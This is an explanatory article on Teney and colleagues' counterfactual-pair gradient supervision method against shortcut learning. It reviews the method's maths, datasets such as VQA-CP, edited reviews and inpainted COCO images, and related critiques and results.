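# Damien Teney on counterfactual examples and gradient supervision against shortcut learning

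## Shortcut learning and pairs of minimally different examples

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning model relies on spurious correlations instead of the features that define its task. A correlation is spurious when it links inputs to labels in the training data but is not part of the task. Supervised training makes shortcuts likely because it adjusts a neural network's parameters until the outputs match the training labels, and any pattern that predicts the labels can produce this match. A network that has learned a shortcut does well on test data from the same source as its training data but fails on out-of-distribution tests, where the correlations between inputs and labels are different.

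In 2020 Damien Teney and his colleagues at the University of Adelaide's Australian Institute for Machine Learning published two methods for preventing shortcut learning. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel) describes how to train networks on the relation between nearly identical examples with different labels. In *Counterfactual Vision and Language Learning* (Abbasnejad, Teney and colleagues), the model generates altered questions and images during training. The first paper appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) and the second at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). They tested both methods on visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a written question about an image.

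The ECCV paper's example of the problem is a system that lists the objects in a photograph. People and dining tables often appear together in training photographs, so the system can learn to report a person wherever it detects a table. This is usually correct, so an ordinary accuracy score doesn't reveal the error unless the system is tested on a photograph of a table with no people. In a similar VQA example from the CVPR paper, the model tends to answer "yellow" to any question about an image that contains a banana.

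Much newer systems behave the same way. Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and a written instruction. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three of these models on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, then again without the instruction.

| Model | Success with instruction (%) | Success without (%) | Success without, LIBERO-Goal tasks only (%) |
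|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 10.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 10.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 3.4 |

In most LIBERO tasks, a robot can infer what to do from the scene alone, because the training demonstrations for each scene cover only a few tasks. The LIBERO-Goal tasks share one fixed scene and differ mainly in the instruction, so success collapses when the instruction is removed. Fang and colleagues also gave the robots new, feasible instructions in familiar scenes. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of trials, and in 78.6% it completed the old training task instead.

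π0 depends far more on the instruction, but that does not mean it looks for the object. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, moved the requested object and found that π0 still reached for the place where the object had stood in training.

### Why more of the same data does not help

Suppose that every training photograph of a table also shows a person. The rules "report a person when a person is visible" and "report a person when a table is visible" fit the data equally well, and a million more photographs from the same source would still fit both. The central argument of the ECCV paper is that a model that generalises should capture the causal mechanisms behind the data, and that more examples from the same biased distribution cannot separate those mechanisms from mere correlation. Teney and colleagues see two possible solutions. One is to build stronger assumptions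 into the model, through network architecture or hand-designed changes to the training data, but they think this only postpones the failure. They choose the other, which is to supply a different kind of information.

In a companion paper, *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization* (2020), the same three authors, Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, put the thesis more strongly, writing that causal properties are "provably impossible to recover" from the joint distribution of inputs and labels alone. They claim only to build a better predictor, not to identify a causal model. The extra information they use is the origin of each example. If one group of annotators mostly picked tennis pictures for questions about sport and another mostly picked football, the link between "What sport" and "tennis" varies from group to group, and a model can learn not to rely on it.

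The argument holds fully only if the two features always occur together. Real collections contain some empty tables, a larger collection contains more of them, and a flexible enough network could in principle learn the right rule from these exceptions. But a larger sample doesn't change their proportion. If people sit at 95 of every 100 tables, the shortcut is right 95% of the time, and training does little to correct it.

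The robot experiments largely support this. *LangForce* (2026) describes a policy trained without any instructions that reached 44.6% success over 24 tasks in the RoboCasa benchmark, against 47.8% for the version with instructions. Its training data hardly required language, and more data of the same kind would not have required it either. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) write that more robot data helps only when it introduces the relevant variation. They trained several models on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position, and then swapped the positions. Some models followed the camera position and ignored the instruction, but the small model SmolVLA did not, although all had trained on the same data. Replacing SmolVLA's pretrained vision-language component with another one made it take the shortcut too. The choice of model therefore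 matters as well as the data, which fits the first of Teney's two ways out better than his dismissal of it suggests. SmolVLA's resistance is narrow, however, since it followed the scene rather than the instruction in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

### What a pair of examples adds

The ECCV paper uses counterfactual pairs, each consisting of two examples that differ as little as possible in content but have different labels. A pair is written as (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), where the distance between x₁ and x₂ is small "in a semantic sense" and y₁ ≠ y₂. Each example is a counterfactual of the other. An example usually has many possible counterfactuals, but a dataset contains at most a few of them.

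In one example, Teney and colleagues pair a review that begins "Great movie, I loved it" with one that begins "Bad movie, I hated it". Both go on to mention the editing and the soundtrack. The text they share cannot explain why their labels differ, so the cause must lie in the few words that differ. With only a single review, any of its several hundred words might be responsible for the label.

Ordinary training discards this information. It runs through the examples in random order and in small batches, so the two reviews appear at different times. The network learns the label for each review but not that the two form a pair. Its decision boundary, the surface in the input space where the predicted label changes, has to pass somewhere between them but can otherwise take almost any shape. Teney and colleagues propose using the vector from one member of the pair to the other to constrain that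 shape.

### Edited reviews and sentences

For text, the ECCV paper takes its pairs from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), who paid crowdworkers to write edited examples for *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They begin by arguing that standard statistics does not distinguish spurious from genuine associations, but causal language does. They define a feature as spuriously correlated with a label if changing the feature would not change whether the label applies. For example, a film's genre may predict whether reviewers liked it, but turning a horror film into a comedy does not turn a complaint into praise.

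The workers revised film reviews from the IMDb dataset, which labels each review positive or negative. They had to make the opposite label apply, keep the review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Some swapped adjectives, some added sarcasm, and one changed a scene from "worst ever" to "wildest ever" and the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. The resulting training set has 1,707 original reviews, each with one edited version.

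A second dataset covers natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the premise says that students are inside a lecture hall. A worker changed the hypothesis from "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", which changed the label from entailment to contradiction. Workers edited the hypothesis and the premise separately, once for each of the two other labels, so every original has four edited versions. The two datasets together cost $10,778 and involved 713 workers.

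Kaushik and colleagues then mixed the edited examples into the training data without using the pairing. A recurrent network trained only on the original reviews scored 79.3% on original test reviews and 55.7% on edited ones, not far above chance. When trained on both, it scored 81.7% on the original reviews and 92.0% on the edited ones. The edited examples therefore help a lot even without the pairing, so a method that uses the pairing should be judged by how much it adds to this gain.

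Human edits are an imperfect guide to what causes a label. Two workers revised each review, and the places they changed overlapped by only about a quarter on average, so each edit reflects one person's choice among many. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) identifies another weakness. An editor who relies on a simple pattern may change only a few of the features that bear on a text's label. The relevant features left unchanged then look irrelevant because they occur with both labels.

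### Images with an object painted out

COCO is a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 object classes, and the ECCV paper uses it for the task of listing which classes are present. The edited examples come from *Towards Causal VQA* (Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz, 2019), which used a generative network to remove objects from COCO images and fill the gaps with plausible background. For example, if a photograph shows a person, a sandwich and a fork, the fork is removed from both the image and its label.

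Agarwal and colleagues made most of these images for nearly the opposite purpose, to check that a VQA model's answer stayed the same when they removed objects irrelevant to the question. Removing an object does change the correct output when the task is to list the objects in the image, so Teney and his co-authors could reuse the images without further annotation. Because large gaps left the images heavily distorted, Agarwal and colleagues removed an object only if its largest instance took up less than 10% of the image. The reused images therefore include no examples in which a larger object was removed.

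### Visual question answering and VQA-CP

A VQA model receives an image and a question and picks an answer from a fixed list, which has about 2,000 candidates in the ECCV paper. The model can take shortcuts based on the question's wording. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) observe in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* that models of the time overwhelmingly answered "2" to questions that begin "how many" and "white" to those that begin "what color is". An ordinary test set does not expose these shortcuts because the same answers are common there too.

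Agrawal and colleagues therefore re-split the data and named the result VQA under Changing Priors (VQA-CP). They pooled the existing training and validation questions and grouped those with the same opening words and answer. For example, "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" are in the same group if both answers are "white", but the dog question is in a different group if its answer is "black". They then assigned each whole group to either the training set or the test set. They used a greedy procedure to pick the groups so that nearly all the words in the test questions also occur in training, and stopped adding groups to the test set when it held about a third of the data. The second version, VQA-CP v2, has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions.

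Under this split, combinations of opening words and answer that are common in training should not occur in the test. In the first version, "tennis" is the most frequent answer to "what sport" questions in training, and "skiing" is the most frequent in the test. A method that always gives the most common training answer for a question's opening words scores 32.1% on ordinary VQA v2 and 8.8% on VQA-CP v2. Stacked Attention Networks, a widely used model that also uses the image, drops from 52.0% to 25.0%.

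To make counterfactual pairs for VQA-CP, Teney and colleagues hide the part of the image that people need to answer the question. They locate this part with human attention maps from *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016). Participants in that study saw a blurred image with a question and its answer, and used the mouse to sharpen regions until someone else could answer from those regions alone. The attention map records where they sharpened the image. The VQA model receives each image as a set of feature vectors, each of which describes one rectangular box. The ECCV method masks every vector whose box overlaps the attention map by more than 0.2, a threshold the researchers chose by inspecting a few examples, and then sets the score of every candidate answer to zero. For the question "What color is the frisbee?", the original example has the answer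 "orange" and the edited example has no correct answer.

A model can learn less from such a pair than from an edited review. The pair marks the evidence for "orange" but doesn't show what would make the answer "red". The zeros are also correct only if nobody could answer once the region is gone, and the attention maps do not establish that. Das and colleagues tested whether the sharpened regions were sufficient. Other people who saw only those regions in focus scored 78.7%, against 80.0% with the full image. Das and colleagues left open whether the regions were also necessary, and they called defining a necessary region in terms of pixels an ill-posed problem. A model might still infer the sport from the crowd after the racket and the player have been removed.

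Das and colleagues collected the maps for 58,475 of the 248,349 training questions in the first version of VQA. Only about 7% of the training examples in the ECCV experiments have a map, and the rest have no counterfactual partner.

### The input gradient

To use a pair as a training signal, we need to measure what a network responds to. A network takes a list of numbers as input and produces an output, such as the score for "person". If one of the input numbers increases very slightly, the score rises or falls at some rate. The input gradient is the vector of these rates, one for each input number, and it points in the direction in which the output rises fastest. The input gradient for "person" points towards the features of people if the network has learned to recognise them, but at least partly towards the features of tables if it has learned the shortcut.

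The ECCV paper computes the gradient with respect to vector representations of images and texts, not pixels or letters. The difference between the two members of a counterfactual pair is a vector in the same space, where a small step can correspond to a change in meaning. Gradient supervision (GS) is an extra training loss that aligns the input gradient with this difference vector.

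## How gradient supervision works

Gradient supervision acts only through the training loss, a measure of the network's errors that training reduces step by step. It leaves the network's structure unchanged.

Suppose a pair consists of a photograph with a fork, x₂, and the same photograph with the fork painted out, x₁. Let f(x) be the network's score for "fork". The method compares the input gradient g of this score at one of the two examples with the difference vector d = x₂ − x₁, which points from the photograph without a fork to the photograph with one. The GS loss is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between g and d:

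L_GS = 1 − (g·d) / (|g| |d|)

Here g·d is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and |g| and |d| are the lengths of the vectors. The loss is 0 when g and d point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

As a small example, suppose the input has two features, the first for tables and the second for forks. Painting out the fork changes only the second feature, so d = (0, 2). If the network has g = (3, 4), its fork score also rises when a table appears. The dot product is 3×0 + 4×2 = 8 and the lengths are 5 and 2, so the cosine is 0.8 and the loss is 0.2. The loss reaches zero when the first entry of g is zero, meaning the table no longer affects the fork score.

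Teney and colleagues add this term to the ordinary loss, which compares the network's outputs with the labels:

L = L_main + λ L_GS

The number λ sets the weight of the new term. Teney and his colleagues chose it on validation data, and the best value was 20 for sentiment analysis and 0.01 for natural language inference. Since L_GS never exceeds 2, it can add up to 40 to the loss in the first task and at most 0.02 in the second. For comparison, a two-class classifier that gives each label a probability of one half has an ordinary loss of about 0.69.

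### Computing the loss

Networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to compute how it changes with each weight. Because g in the GS loss is already a derivative, computing how g changes with each weight requires a second-order derivative. Teney and colleagues say this adds two backward passes through the whole model for each batch of examples.

A network with many outputs, such as 80 object classes or 2,000 candidate answers, has a separate gradient for each one. The method applies the GS loss only to a class, such as "fork", that has a positive example in the pair. Many networks end in a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so a rise in one probability lowers the others. To keep the classes separate, the method takes the gradient of the raw score, or logit, before the softmax.

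In the COCO experiments, a pretrained network converts each photograph into 2,048 features, and g has one entry for each feature. Gradient supervision therefore shapes only the layers after this conversion. If the pretrained network mixes the evidence for forks and tables in the same features, the GS loss cannot separate the two kinds of evidence.

### The sentiment model

The sentiment classifier in the ECCV paper is simple enough to show exactly what the loss does. It keeps at most 32 words of each review, represents each word by an embedding of 50 numbers, and averages these embeddings into a vector x. It then computes a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a vector of 50 weights and b is a constant.

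The gradient of this score is w, whatever the review. The final step converts the score into a probability, which rescales the gradient but doesn't turn it, so the cosine stays the same. Averaged over all pairs, the GS loss is

1 − (w/|w|)·m

where m is the mean of the difference vectors after each has been scaled to length 1. The loss therefore turns one weight vector towards the average direction from negative to positive reviews. The decision boundary is flat both with and without gradient supervision, and only its tilt changes. This is much less than the general description of the method suggests, in which the loss shapes a curved boundary around each pair. Training also adjusts the word embeddings, which start from random values, so the difference vectors themselves shift as it proceeds.

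The 32-word limit is a further problem because the reviews are often several hundred words long. An edit outside the 32 words has no effect on d. If all the edits to a review fall outside them, the two shortened reviews are identical despite having opposite labels, so d is zero and the cosine is undefined.

### The Taylor-expansion argument

Teney and colleagues justify the loss with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives at that point:

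f(x₂) = f(x₁) + g·(x₂ − x₁) + higher-order terms

If x₁ and x₂ are close together, the higher-order terms are negligible, and the two scores differ by roughly g·d. Because the labels differ, the scores should differ as much as possible, so g·d should be large. For vectors of fixed length, the dot product is largest when they point the same way, so the GS loss pushes g to align with d.

The signs in the published equations need some care, but this is only a matter of notation. The paper defines the target at any example as the vector from that example to its counterfactual. This is correct if the score should be higher at the counterfactual. If the score should be lower, as when a fork is removed from a photograph, the sign must be reversed. Otherwise the two examples in a pair would push a linear classifier's gradient in opposite directions, and their losses would always add up to 2. Drawing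 d from the example without the label to the example with it, as above, avoids the problem.

A more serious difficulty is that the expansion requires pairs that are close in feature space, while the paper defines them as close in meaning, and the two often differ. Swapping one word among 32 moves the average embedding only a little, and for a linear model the expansion is exact at any distance. But the VQA experiments mask every feature vector that overlaps the region people looked at, which can be a large part of the input. The paper also assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, so that a constraint at x₁ also holds approximately at nearby points. Its COCO and inference models use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which make the score piecewise linear, so the gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the edges. A network can therefore have the correct gradient at x₁ and a quite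 different one halfway to x₂.

The cosine also does not depend on the size of the gradient. A network with g = (0, 0.001) has a GS loss of zero, although its score hardly responds to the fork. The ordinary loss has to correct this by requiring different outputs for the two examples.

The expansion also doesn't explain why gradient supervision should discourage shortcuts. In the fork example, g·d is 8 for both g = (3, 4) and g = (0, 4), so a large dot product is no reason to prefer the network that ignores the table. The loss favours that network because |g| is in the denominator. Every feature that the network responds to makes |g| larger, but only the edited features contribute to g·d, so the loss penalises any response to a feature that the edit left unchanged.

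### Valid features that the edit left alone

Some of those features may be valid, because an edit shows only one change that is sufficient to alter the label, and there may be many others. Suppose a review's three features are the film's genre, the reviewer's adjectives and the star rating. An editor changes only the adjectives, so d = (0, 2, 0). A model that responds to both the adjectives and the rating might have g = (0, 4, 3). Its GS loss is 0.2, the same as for the model that used the table as a shortcut.

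Varied edits reduce the problem. If half the editors change only the adjectives and half change only the rating, a linear model reaches its lowest average loss, about 0.29, when it gives equal weight to both features and no weight to the genre. A more flexible network could reach a lower loss but perform worse in practice by responding to whichever feature the editor changed in each training review.

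Nitish Joshi and He He studied the same problem for ordinary training on edited examples in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In one of their examples, the premise describes two children eating a pizza, and an editor makes a true hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking". A simple word-counting model trained on this pair would give weight only to the verbs, so it would miss the contradiction when another hypothesis mentions three children.

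Joshi and He analyse this in a linear model with robust features, whose relation to the label stays the same at test time, and spurious features, whose relation changes. If the edits move all the robust features to their typical values for the opposite label, least-squares training gives the spurious features no weight. If the edits move only some of them, the remaining robust features also get no weight. They state that incomplete edits give a higher test error than training without edits whenever a, the share of the robust signal that the edits cover (measured by squared strength), is below about 0.77. Solving their model as they set it out gives a lower threshold of 0.5, since the error is 1/6 without edits and (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)) with them.

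They then tested the idea on the edited inference examples of Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton. They sorted the edits by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on 700 original examples and 700 edited examples of a single type. The baseline used 1,400 unedited examples. The table gives the accuracy on three kinds of edited test example.

| Training data | Word replaced (%) | Words inserted (%) | Negation changed (%) |
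|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples only | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| Edits that replace phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Models trained on word replacements or insertions did best on the type of edit they had seen and worse than the baseline on the others. Models trained on phrase replacements, a broader category that overlaps with word replacement, generalized better to other types. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the harm was smaller, and training on some types of edit improved accuracy on others.

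Joshi and He found that accuracy on MultiNLI, an inference dataset from other sources, rose when they increased the number of edit types while keeping the number of examples fixed. Adding more edited data of the same kind was less useful. The edited examples beat an equal number of unedited ones only below about 2,000 examples. With the full edited set, RoBERTa scored 70.0% on MultiNLI, compared with 73.8% with unedited data. Huang, Liu and Bowman had similarly found in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) that adding edited examples to the originals helped, but no more than adding a similar number of new unedited examples.

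The edits can even strengthen a spurious correlation. In the original inference data, hypotheses with words such as "not" are usually contradictions, and this pattern is stronger in the edited data. On a test where a negation word appears without a contradiction, accuracy fell from 57.5% with unedited training data to 49.6% with edited data.

Joshi and He did not test gradient supervision, but their results suggest that it could worsen models' neglect of unedited features. Ordinary training on incomplete edits removes the correlation between an unedited feature and the label, and the GS loss adds a penalty for using that feature. Joshi and He propose limiting a model's reliance on the edited features as one remedy, which is close to the opposite of gradient supervision. *Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (2023) later called the neglect of unedited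 features the "myopia phenomenon".

### The case for edited data

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, defend the view that edits mark the features that matter. They also start from a linear model. One feature causes the label, and a second is correlated with the first only because the two share a hidden cause. The model gives the second feature no weight if the causal feature is measured perfectly, but uses it to compensate if the measurement is noisy. They argue that a neural network's imperfect representation of a text has an effect like noise. An edit changes the causal feature but not the second one, which breaks the second feature's correlation with the label.

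This implies that replacing the edited words with random words should make a model generalise worse, while replacing the unedited words should push it towards the causal features. They tried both on the film reviews with a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, which they tested on film reviews and Yelp reviews of businesses. Randomising all the edited words lowered accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 points on Yelp. Randomising the unedited words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 points on Yelp.

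Words selected by a model's own attention or input gradients did not produce this pattern. This supports using human edits to supervise the gradient, since the gradient of an ordinarily trained model is a poor guide to which words matter.

The experiment shows that the edited words carry information that transfers to new domains, but not that the other words carry none. When Kaushik and colleagues repeated it with BERT, another pretrained language model, its score on Yelp fell by 13.6 points with the unedited words randomised and by 31.4 points with the edited words randomised. The smaller drop is still substantial, and some of it may come from valid features that the editors left alone. Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative. It is compatible with Joshi and He's, because edits can identify real causes of a label and still miss others.

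### Other ways to use input gradients

A looser constraint avoids the penalty on unedited features. Erskine, Clifford and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Gradient Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper from the University of Bristol, control only the slope of the score along the line to the counterfactual. Let u be a vector of length 1 that points from an example to its counterfactual. The slope is s = g·u, where g is the gradient of the logit for the example's true class. It should be negative, because the score for that class should fall along the way. They compare three losses:

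- Sign: tanh(200s) + 1, which is close to 0 for a negative slope and close to 2 for a positive one
- ReLU: max(0, s), which penalises a positive slope in proportion to its size
- Softplus: log(1 + e^(as))/b, a smooth version of ReLU in which the constants a and b set the strength

The total loss is a weighted average of one of these losses and the ordinary loss. For the review with g = (0, 4, 3), the direction to the counterfactual is u = (0, −1, 0), so the slope is −4 and the ReLU loss is zero. The model can therefore keep using the star rating. But the network with g = (3, 4) in the fork example also has a slope of −4, so it can keep using the table. The Bristol loss doesn't constrain the rest of the gradient, so it allows both valid features and shortcuts there. The softplus version takes account of the gradient's size, which the cosine ignores, because its loss keeps decreasing as an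 already negative slope gets steeper.

Teney's later *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) uses input gradients without any pairs. It builds on the finding that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns and can miss complex ones that predict the labels equally well. The method trains many models in parallel on the same data, up to 96 in some experiments, and penalises the dot products between their input gradients. Each model must still predict the labels, but the penalty discourages any two of them from relying on the same features.

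Gradients suit this comparison better than internal activations because two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order. Their activations then differ even though their input gradients are identical. The researchers also tried the cosine that gradient supervision uses, and it worked no better than the plain dot product.

The method does not guarantee that one model will learn the valid features and another the spurious ones, as the supplementary material to *Evading the Simplicity Bias* acknowledges. Someone must still choose among the trained models, and the original training data is not enough to make that choice. The supplement lists options that include out-of-distribution validation data, expert inspection of what each model relies on, and contrast sets, which are test examples that experts have edited slightly, usually to change the label.

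## What gradient supervision achieved in tests

Teney and colleagues tested gradient supervision on sentiment analysis, natural language inference, listing the objects in COCO photographs, and VQA. They used simple models because they aimed to cover many tasks rather than set records. For the first three tasks, they trained each model on original examples alone, then on original and edited examples together, and then on both with the GS loss. Comparing the first two runs measures the gain from adding edited examples, and comparing the last two measures the further gain from using the pairing between originals and edits. They also ran a control in which the GS loss used random pairs.

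### Sentiment analysis and inference

The table gives accuracy in percent. Amazon, Twitter, Yelp and MultiNLI are test sets from other sources, on which the models had no training.

| Test set | Originals only | With edited examples | With GS | GS, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, original | 82.6 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 49.2 |
| Film reviews, edited | 55.3 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 52.0 |
| Amazon | 78.6 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 47.4 |
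| Twitter | 61.0 | 63.1 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| Yelp | 82.8 | 87.4 | 88.8 | 57.4 |
| Inference, original | 42.0 | 39.1 | 44.4 | 40.4 |
| Inference, edited | 59.0 | 57.8 | 61.2 | 58.6 |
| MultiNLI | 46.0 | 42.4 | 46.8 | 45.7 |

Training on edited examples raised accuracy on edited film reviews by 33.4 points, and adding the gradient supervision (GS) loss raised it by another 2.5. The test set has 488 edited reviews, so the GS loss gave 12 more correct answers. A gain that small could be due to chance, but accuracy also rose on the other four sentiment test sets. The main table mistakenly repeats the Amazon scores in the Yelp column, and Teney and his co-authors give the correct Yelp scores in the supplement.

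The inference results are harder to interpret. Chance accuracy is about 33%, so a model that scores 44.4% on the original test examples has learned little of the task. The model trained only on original examples also did 17 points better on edited test examples than on original ones. The ECCV paper does not explain this gap, which is the opposite of the sentiment result and of what one would expect from a model that relies on shortcuts in the original data.

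Adding edited examples to the training data lowered accuracy on all three inference tests, so much of the gain from the GS loss made up for this drop. On MultiNLI, accuracy with the GS loss was 4.4 points higher than when training on the same examples without it, but only 0.8 points higher than when training on the originals alone. Teney and colleagues suggest that the edited sentences lowered accuracy because they are unnatural and offer few easy language cues.

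Huang, Liu and Bowman examined the same edited data with a much stronger model, RoBERTa, in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They fine-tuned it on three training sets: 1,700 original examples from the inference dataset SNLI, the same originals plus their edited versions (8,300 examples in total), and 8,300 unedited SNLI examples. They trained 20 models in each round, with randomly chosen settings, and compared the median scores. On MultiNLI, they found that edited examples help no more than new unedited ones.

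Huang and colleagues also tested the models on hypotheses with the words "and false is not true" added. These words don't change the correct label, but they introduce a negation, which models tend to associate with contradiction. Models trained on the edited set did worse than those trained on either alternative, including the 1,700 originals that the edited set contains. They point to a lack of variety as one weakness of edited data. The edited set has about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set.

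They did not test gradient supervision, but the ECCV paper's inference experiments don't include the comparison they made. Those experiments show that the GS loss makes better use of edited examples than plain mixing does. The experiments don't show that collecting edits and adding the GS loss works better than collecting the same number of new examples.

### Objects in COCO photographs

The COCO experiment used far more data, about 322,000 original and edited training images. For each class, the model ranks images by its score for that class. Performance is measured by mean average precision, which is higher when the images that contain the object are nearer the top.

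| Test images | Originals only | With edited examples | With GS | GS, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.8 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 71.8 |
| Edited | 58.1 | 64.0 | 65.2 | 63.9 |
| Hard edited | 54.8 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 56.1 |

Of the 3,361 edited images, 614 are called "hard" because their combination of objects never occurs in training. They are the best test of whether a model has stopped relying on which objects usually appear together. On these images, the GS loss added 1.7 points, while the edited examples added 1.2.

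Edited test images contain the same kind of painted-in patches as edited training images, so a model could score better on them partly by learning that a patch means a missing object. The difference vector in the GS loss includes any trace the patch leaves in the features. The GS loss still raised the score on the original images, which have no patches, by 0.8 points.

### The control with random pairs

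With random pairs, the sentiment model's accuracy on film reviews fell to about chance. Teney and colleagues take this as confirmation that the relation between paired examples is valuable. But the weight λ was 20 in this task, which makes the result less informative than it looks.

For the linear sentiment model, the GS loss depends on the average direction of the difference vectors. If the pairs are random, the differences point in all directions and largely cancel out. Each batch of 32 examples still pulls the model's weights in some direction, and with λ, the weight on the GS loss, set to 20, these pulls can overwhelm the ordinary loss, which starts at about 0.69. The collapse shows that a strong push in meaningless directions prevents learning. The 2.5-point gain over training without the GS loss is the relevant measure of how much the right directions help, not the collapse. A fairer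 control would choose λ again for the random pairs, which would probably give a value near zero and a score close to the 88.7% of ordinary training.

The paper also does not explain how the random pairs were chosen. If each pair had matched a negative review with an unrelated positive one, the average difference would still have pointed from negative to positive, and the classifier should have learned something. The collapse suggests the pairs were chosen without regard to the labels.

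The collapsed model still scored 61.2% on Twitter, slightly more than the model trained normally on original reviews, probably because the collapsed model mostly gave the label that is more common in the Twitter data. If so, the 65.4% with gradient supervision is a modest result.

In the inference task, where λ was only 0.01, random pairs did no such damage and even beat ordinary training on the edited data in all three tests. On MultiNLI they raised accuracy from 42.4% to 45.7%, three quarters of the gain from the correct pairs. Either the extra loss helps for some reason unrelated to counterfactuals, or scores vary by several points between training runs.

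The COCO control is the most convincing. Training with random pairs left every score within 0.3 points of ordinary training, while training with correct pairs raised the scores by 0.8 to 1.7 points.

### Visual question answering

Teney and colleagues added gradient supervision to two models for VQA-CP. The weaker is BUTD, a standard VQA model that uses attention to weigh the regions of an image. The stronger adds the training procedure from *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization*, which they had tuned for the language biases in VQA-CP. They set aside 8,000 training questions for validation.

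They also made a "focused" test set by reversing the way they built the edited examples. They kept the image regions that people looked at to answer the question and masked the rest. Removing the distracting background should make the questions easier, unless the model was relying on that background. The table compares training on edited examples with and without the GS loss.

| Questions | VQA-CP test, no GS (%) | VQA-CP test, GS (%) | Focused test, no GS (%) | Focused test, GS (%) |
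|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model, all | 46.0 | 46.8 | 44.2 | 46.2 |
| Stronger model, yes/no | 61.3 | 64.5 | 57.3 | 63.5 |
| Stronger model, number | 15.6 | 15.3 | 9.2 | 10.5 |
| Stronger model, other | 46.0 | 45.9 | 42.2 | 41.4 |
| Weaker model, other only | 45.0 | 44.7 | 40.6 | 38.3 |

On the VQA-CP test, the GS loss improves accuracy only on yes/no questions, contrary to the paper's claim that each addition improves performance on most question types. According to the paper, the focused test shows the expected improvements more clearly. The overall score does rise by 2.0 points there, but mostly because of yes/no questions, and accuracy on "other" questions falls for both models. These questions have open-ended answers, such as colours and objects, and looking at the right region should matter most for them.

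Yes/no scores are a poor basis for the claim. In the supplement, Teney and his co-authors warn that a model can exceed 62% on these questions by answering at random or by always giving the same answer. The GS loss moved the stronger model from just below that level to just above it. They also describe the variance on yes/no and number questions as extremely high, so they tested "other" questions separately. On those questions, with the weaker model, the edited examples raised accuracy from 43.3% to 45.0% and the GS loss lowered it to 44.7%.

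Edited examples also account for most of the overall gain with the stronger model. The unshuffling procedure scored 42.4% without them. Adding them raised accuracy by 3.6 points, and adding the GS loss raised it by another 0.8. Most of the gain from edited examples came from yes/no questions here too, where accuracy rose from 47.7% to 61.3%, while accuracy on "other" questions fell from 47.2% to 46.0%.

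### The criticism of VQA-CP

Later in 2020 Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel joined researchers from Adobe and the Rochester Institute of Technology to write *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), which criticises how the field uses VQA-CP. They identify three faults in published work:

- Many methods exploit the way VQA-CP was built, since a model gains simply by avoiding the answers that were common in training.
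- Many researchers use the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, because VQA-CP has no official validation set.
- To check that a method still works on ordinary data, researchers usually retrain the model on VQA v2. This tests a different model, and the answers in VQA v2 are balanced enough to hide the damage.

To show how much these faults matter, they built methods with no practical use. One draws an answer at random from the training answers to questions with the same opening words. Another inverts the frequencies of those answers, so it prefers rare ones. A third takes the trained BUTD model and rules out its highest-scoring answer. They also trained BUTD with an extra loss that pairs each question with a random image and penalises a high score for the correct answer. The table's last column gives accuracy on questions held out from the training set.

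| Method | Yes/no (%) | Number (%) | Other (%) | All (%) | Held-out training questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 25.9 | 9.3 | 2.6 | 10.4 | 37.6 |
| Random answers, inverted | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 24.4 |
| BUTD | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 64.7 |
| BUTD, top answer ruled out | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 30.9 |
| BUTD, random-image loss | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 55.4 | 54.2 |
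| Gradient supervision | 64.5 | 15.3 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 62.4 |

Inverted random answers, which don't use the image, beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. The random-image loss, at the setting shown, gave the best overall score but lowered the score on held-out training questions by about 10 points.

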